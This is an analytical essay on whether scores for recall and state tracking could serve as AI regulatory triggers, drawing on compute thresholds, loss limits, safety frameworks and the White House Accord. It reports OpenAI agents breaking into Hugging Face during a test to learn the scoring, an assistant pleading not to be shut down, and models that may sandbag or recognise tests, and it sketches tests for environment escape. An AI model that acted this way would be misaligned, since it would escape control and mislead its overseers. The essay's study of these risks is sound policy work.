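The number of training operations is a proxy for a model's ability, and recent disclosures suggest that it is a weaker one than legislators assumed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He added that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss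 capable models, and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵.

According to backslashN's forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes training after the main run. A commenter there points out that the word "most" allows for the company's largest models having used more. So the statement shows that a developer can build a frontier model without reaching the threshold, but not that every leading model falls outside California's law.

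This weakness doesn't make a score for state tracking a good replacement. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider several factors when it reviews the definition of a frontier model, including how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, according to the text in AGORA. The table applies these criteria to four possible triggers.

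| Trigger | Can the developer tell before training? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Yes, roughly | Yes | Only with the developer's records |
| Prediction error after the main training run | It can forecast it | Fairly, if everyone uses the same text | Only with access to that version of the model |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | No | No | Partly |
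| Recall and state tracking | No | No | Partly, but many tests of copying need the training data |

The score does worst on the criteria that make compute attractive to legislators. Any advantage it has over compute would have to be in judging risk more accurately, and nobody has shown that it does.

### What happened when somebody proposed a single number

A current dispute over another measure suggests how a single score might fail. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a model's average error in predicting text after its main training run. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks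 as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later and can add a great deal of ability.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
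| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on the main training run might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise reward instead of doing the intended task.

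Loss does not distinguish recall from computation either, but it is far better defined than any combined score for regurgitation and world-model use. If developers can't agree on loss as a limit, they seem unlikely to agree on a score with contested parts and arbitrary weights. Kaplan recommends using several methods together, including benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company.

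### Known and novel threats

Developers' safety frameworks come closer to distinguishing between repeating known material and working out something new. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, for example by helping a person with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches *Critical* if it presents a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, such as an expert using it to develop a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

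For biological and chemical threats, a High rating depends on how much more a model helps than the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A model can therefore count as giving significant help even if rival chatbots now give the same help. The later governance framework adds a lower tier for models whose help with such weapons is little better than public information or a search engine.

"Known" and "novel" describe the threat and not how the model arrived at its answer, so all four combinations are possible.

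| | The model could recite it | Somebody has to work it out or find it |
|---|---|---|
| Known threat | A published recipe | The reason a novice's attempt at the recipe failed |
| Novel threat | A leaked report on a secret weapon | A software flaw nobody has described |

The top right-hand case matters because OpenAI lists successful troubleshooting among its examples of dangerous help for novices. A model that only recites its training text would do badly at this, because troubleshooting requires inferring what has gone wrong in a particular laboratory. So the state tracking that interests researchers may already matter at the lower threshold. At the higher threshold, a model might find a new software flaw through many attempts that each take little compute, as a fuzzer does.

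In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for any model. According to *Path to Astra*, the model, if suitably equipped, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction at every stage. Because the flaws are unknown, Astra can't be recalling published attacks on them. OpenAI's decision did not depend on whether Astra represents the systems it attacks, and OpenAI would probably have kept the same safeguards if it didn't.

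OpenAI may soon change these thresholds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

### Does misconduct imitate a story or follow from the situation?

The mechanism seems to matter more when a model misbehaves during a test. The model may be continuing a familiar kind of story, as Grosse and colleagues suspected of the assistant that pleaded not to be shut down. Or it may represent its situation, including what it has to gain, and act on that.

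Testers could distinguish imitation from a response to the facts by changing the wording and the facts independently. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment in 30 per cent of runs when the instructions read like a thriller, but in 4 per cent when a dull memo describes the same situation. This would suggest imitation. If the rate instead stayed at 30 per cent under both wordings but fell to 4 per cent when escape no longer helped with the task, the agent would seem to be responding to the facts. The result could also be mixed, since a model can play a character in a story while tracking the story's facts accurately.

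The Hugging Face break-in fits the second reading somewhat better. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. That is a practical aim in their actual situation and not an obvious science-fiction plot. But training that rewards high scores could also produce a habit of looking for the scoring rules, and the habit might persist where it serves no purpose. A tester could check by giving the agents the scoring rules at the start and seeing whether they still searched for them.

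The explanation makes no difference to the company whose systems the agents entered. It matters for prevention, because removing stories about rogue machines from the training data would not fix a problem caused by rewards.

Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates this trend. The larger models may behave better, or they may recognise tests more often, and the scores alone can't show which.

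### What a model's reports about itself can show

A similar dispute concerns model outputs such as "I am afraid" or "I am in pain". The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a "gaming problem" in their essay *What Has Feelings?* (2023). We look for signs of feeling in behaviour, but a language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing about feelings and can reproduce those signs whether or not it feels anything. An octopus that tends a wound did not learn to do so from human writing, so its behaviour is better evidence of feeling.

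A measure of regurgitation could give us reason to doubt a particular report of experience. If a model's description of its loneliness closely follows a passage in a novel, and similar descriptions disappear when researchers train the model without such passages, we have little reason to take the description as testimony. But originality wouldn't show that a report is testimony. A model could write an entirely original account of fear by representing what a frightened person would say, which requires a model of people but no experience of its own.

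Researchers can check some self-reports, such as a claim to have added two numbers column by column, against the network's activity. They can also change that activity, and if the report changes to match, that would show that the report depends on an internal state. A score for state tracking cannot show whether any such state involves experience, so it would be a mistake to base rules about the welfare of models on one.

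### Disclosure and safety cases

Disclosure is the least risky use of these measures. Large developers could add results for copying, robustness to changes and state tracking to the risk summaries they already publish under SB 53. Readers would need each result separately, with the prompts, the number of attempts and the subjects tested. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must describe what they left out and why. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an auditor could check it later.

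Anthropic has begun to disclose other measures voluntarily. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor such figures. Voluntary disclosure lets researchers find out which measures predict anything before a law depends on them. The main danger is that a headline number such as "5 per cent regurgitation" reassures people about unrelated risks.

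A safety case is more demanding. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines it as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard.

Evidence of state tracking would support some claims in a safety case much better than others. For example, a developer might claim that an assistant will notice when a patient's record changes and revise its advice. Testers can alter thousands of records and count the failures, and a good result on unfamiliar cases directly supports the claim. A low score for state tracking is only weak support for the claim that a model can't guide a novice through making a weapon, because the testers may have prompted the model badly, or the model may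 have deliberately underperformed or memorised instructions that are good enough. For claims about what a model can't do, the measures would be at most a minor part of the case.

### Errors at a cut-off

A legal trigger needs a cut-off, and a noisy score will put some models on the wrong side of it. Suppose stricter duties apply to any model that scores above 0.5 for state tracking, and the test has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a model with a true score of 0.45, one standard error below the cut-off, will score above it about 16 per cent of the time. A model with a true score of 0.55 will score below the cut-off equally often and avoid the stricter duties.

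Developers could exploit this by repeating the test and submitting only the lowest result. For the model at 0.55, four independent tests would raise the chance of escaping from 16 to 50 per cent (1 − 0.84⁴). To prevent this, the regulator would have to run the test itself or require developers to report every attempt.

A standard error of 0.05 is about what 100 independent pass-or-fail questions would give. With 400 questions it falls to 0.025, and the model at 0.45 crosses the cut-off only 2.3 per cent of the time. But more questions do not reduce errors that come from the test's design. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the minimum probability for a token from 1 to 0.01 per cent, a taxi network's same-state score rose from 0.46 to 0.79. That change alone would move the network across the cut-off.

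A regulator could also add a safety margin, as OpenAI has done with its own thresholds. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra had. In our example, a regulator who wanted a model with a true score of 0.5 to escape the stricter duties no more than 5 per cent of the time would exempt only models that scored below about 0.418. The model with a true score of 0.45 would then face those duties about 74 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable if the threshold marks a serious danger, but it is much harder to justify if the score's connection to danger is uncertain.

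Duties that increase gradually with the score would avoid a sudden jump at 0.5, but they would need a scale with equal steps. A cut-off needs only a scale that puts models in the right order, whereas a rule that added ten hours of auditing for every 0.1 would also assume that going from 0.2 to 0.3 matters as much as going from 0.8 to 0.9. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps like degrees Celsius, each of which is the same increase in temperature.

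Legislators would also have to decide whether a high or a low score should bring stricter duties. A high score for state tracking might justify stricter duties for a model that could plan a cyberattack, but fewer checks for one that gives directions to ambulances. If duties depended on the score, developers would have a reason to train their models to get a favorable one. Using the score as a legal trigger therefore seems the worst of the four uses, at least for now.

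### Liability after something goes wrong

Liability, the fourth use, differs from the others because a court looks back at a particular harm. An average does little to explain a single output. Knowing that a model copies in 5 per cent of its answers doesn't show whether it copied the answer that injured somebody. The court would learn more from the record of the conversation, the pages the model retrieved, and tests that repeat the request with small changes.

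The measures could be more useful in showing what a developer should have foreseen. Suppose a company's own tests found that its model gave wrong drug doses when a patient's weight was written in an unfamiliar format, and the company sold the model to hospitals without a warning. The failed tests would be enough to show that the company should have foreseen the error, so a patient's lawyer would not need to prove anything about world models. But a rule that made such results important in court could discourage companies from running the tests. Requiring a minimum set of tests would reduce the incentive to avoid them.

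The new state laws leave most of this to ordinary liability law. Gluck notes that New York's act gives individuals no right to sue under it. The legislature also dropped two conditions from an earlier version, under which the harm had to be a likely result of what the developer did and the developer's conduct had to have played a substantial part in causing it. Like California's law, the act now covers risks that a model would "materially contribute" to. A model can do that by reciting a text or by working something out, so the change doesn't make it more important to know which one it did.

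### Could the White House Accord include such a measure?

The next chance to try these measures may be the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, and the companies are to develop standards together.

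The accord's controls have to monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, so a company could measure recall or state tracking by including altered and unfamiliar tasks in that monitoring. The external auditor has the narrower job of assessing whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran its state-tracking tests properly without checking whether those tests predict anything.

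The timetable is also too short to validate a combined score. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. In that time, the companies could realistically agree on simpler steps, such as changing the details of every published test before using it and giving auditors enough access to run extraction tests on the training data.

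Auditors could then compare the results with the failures that companies later find once the models are in use. The accord says it may make sense to write its steps into law as the technology develops. By then, legislators could have evidence on whether models that tracked state better in tests had also failed less often in use.
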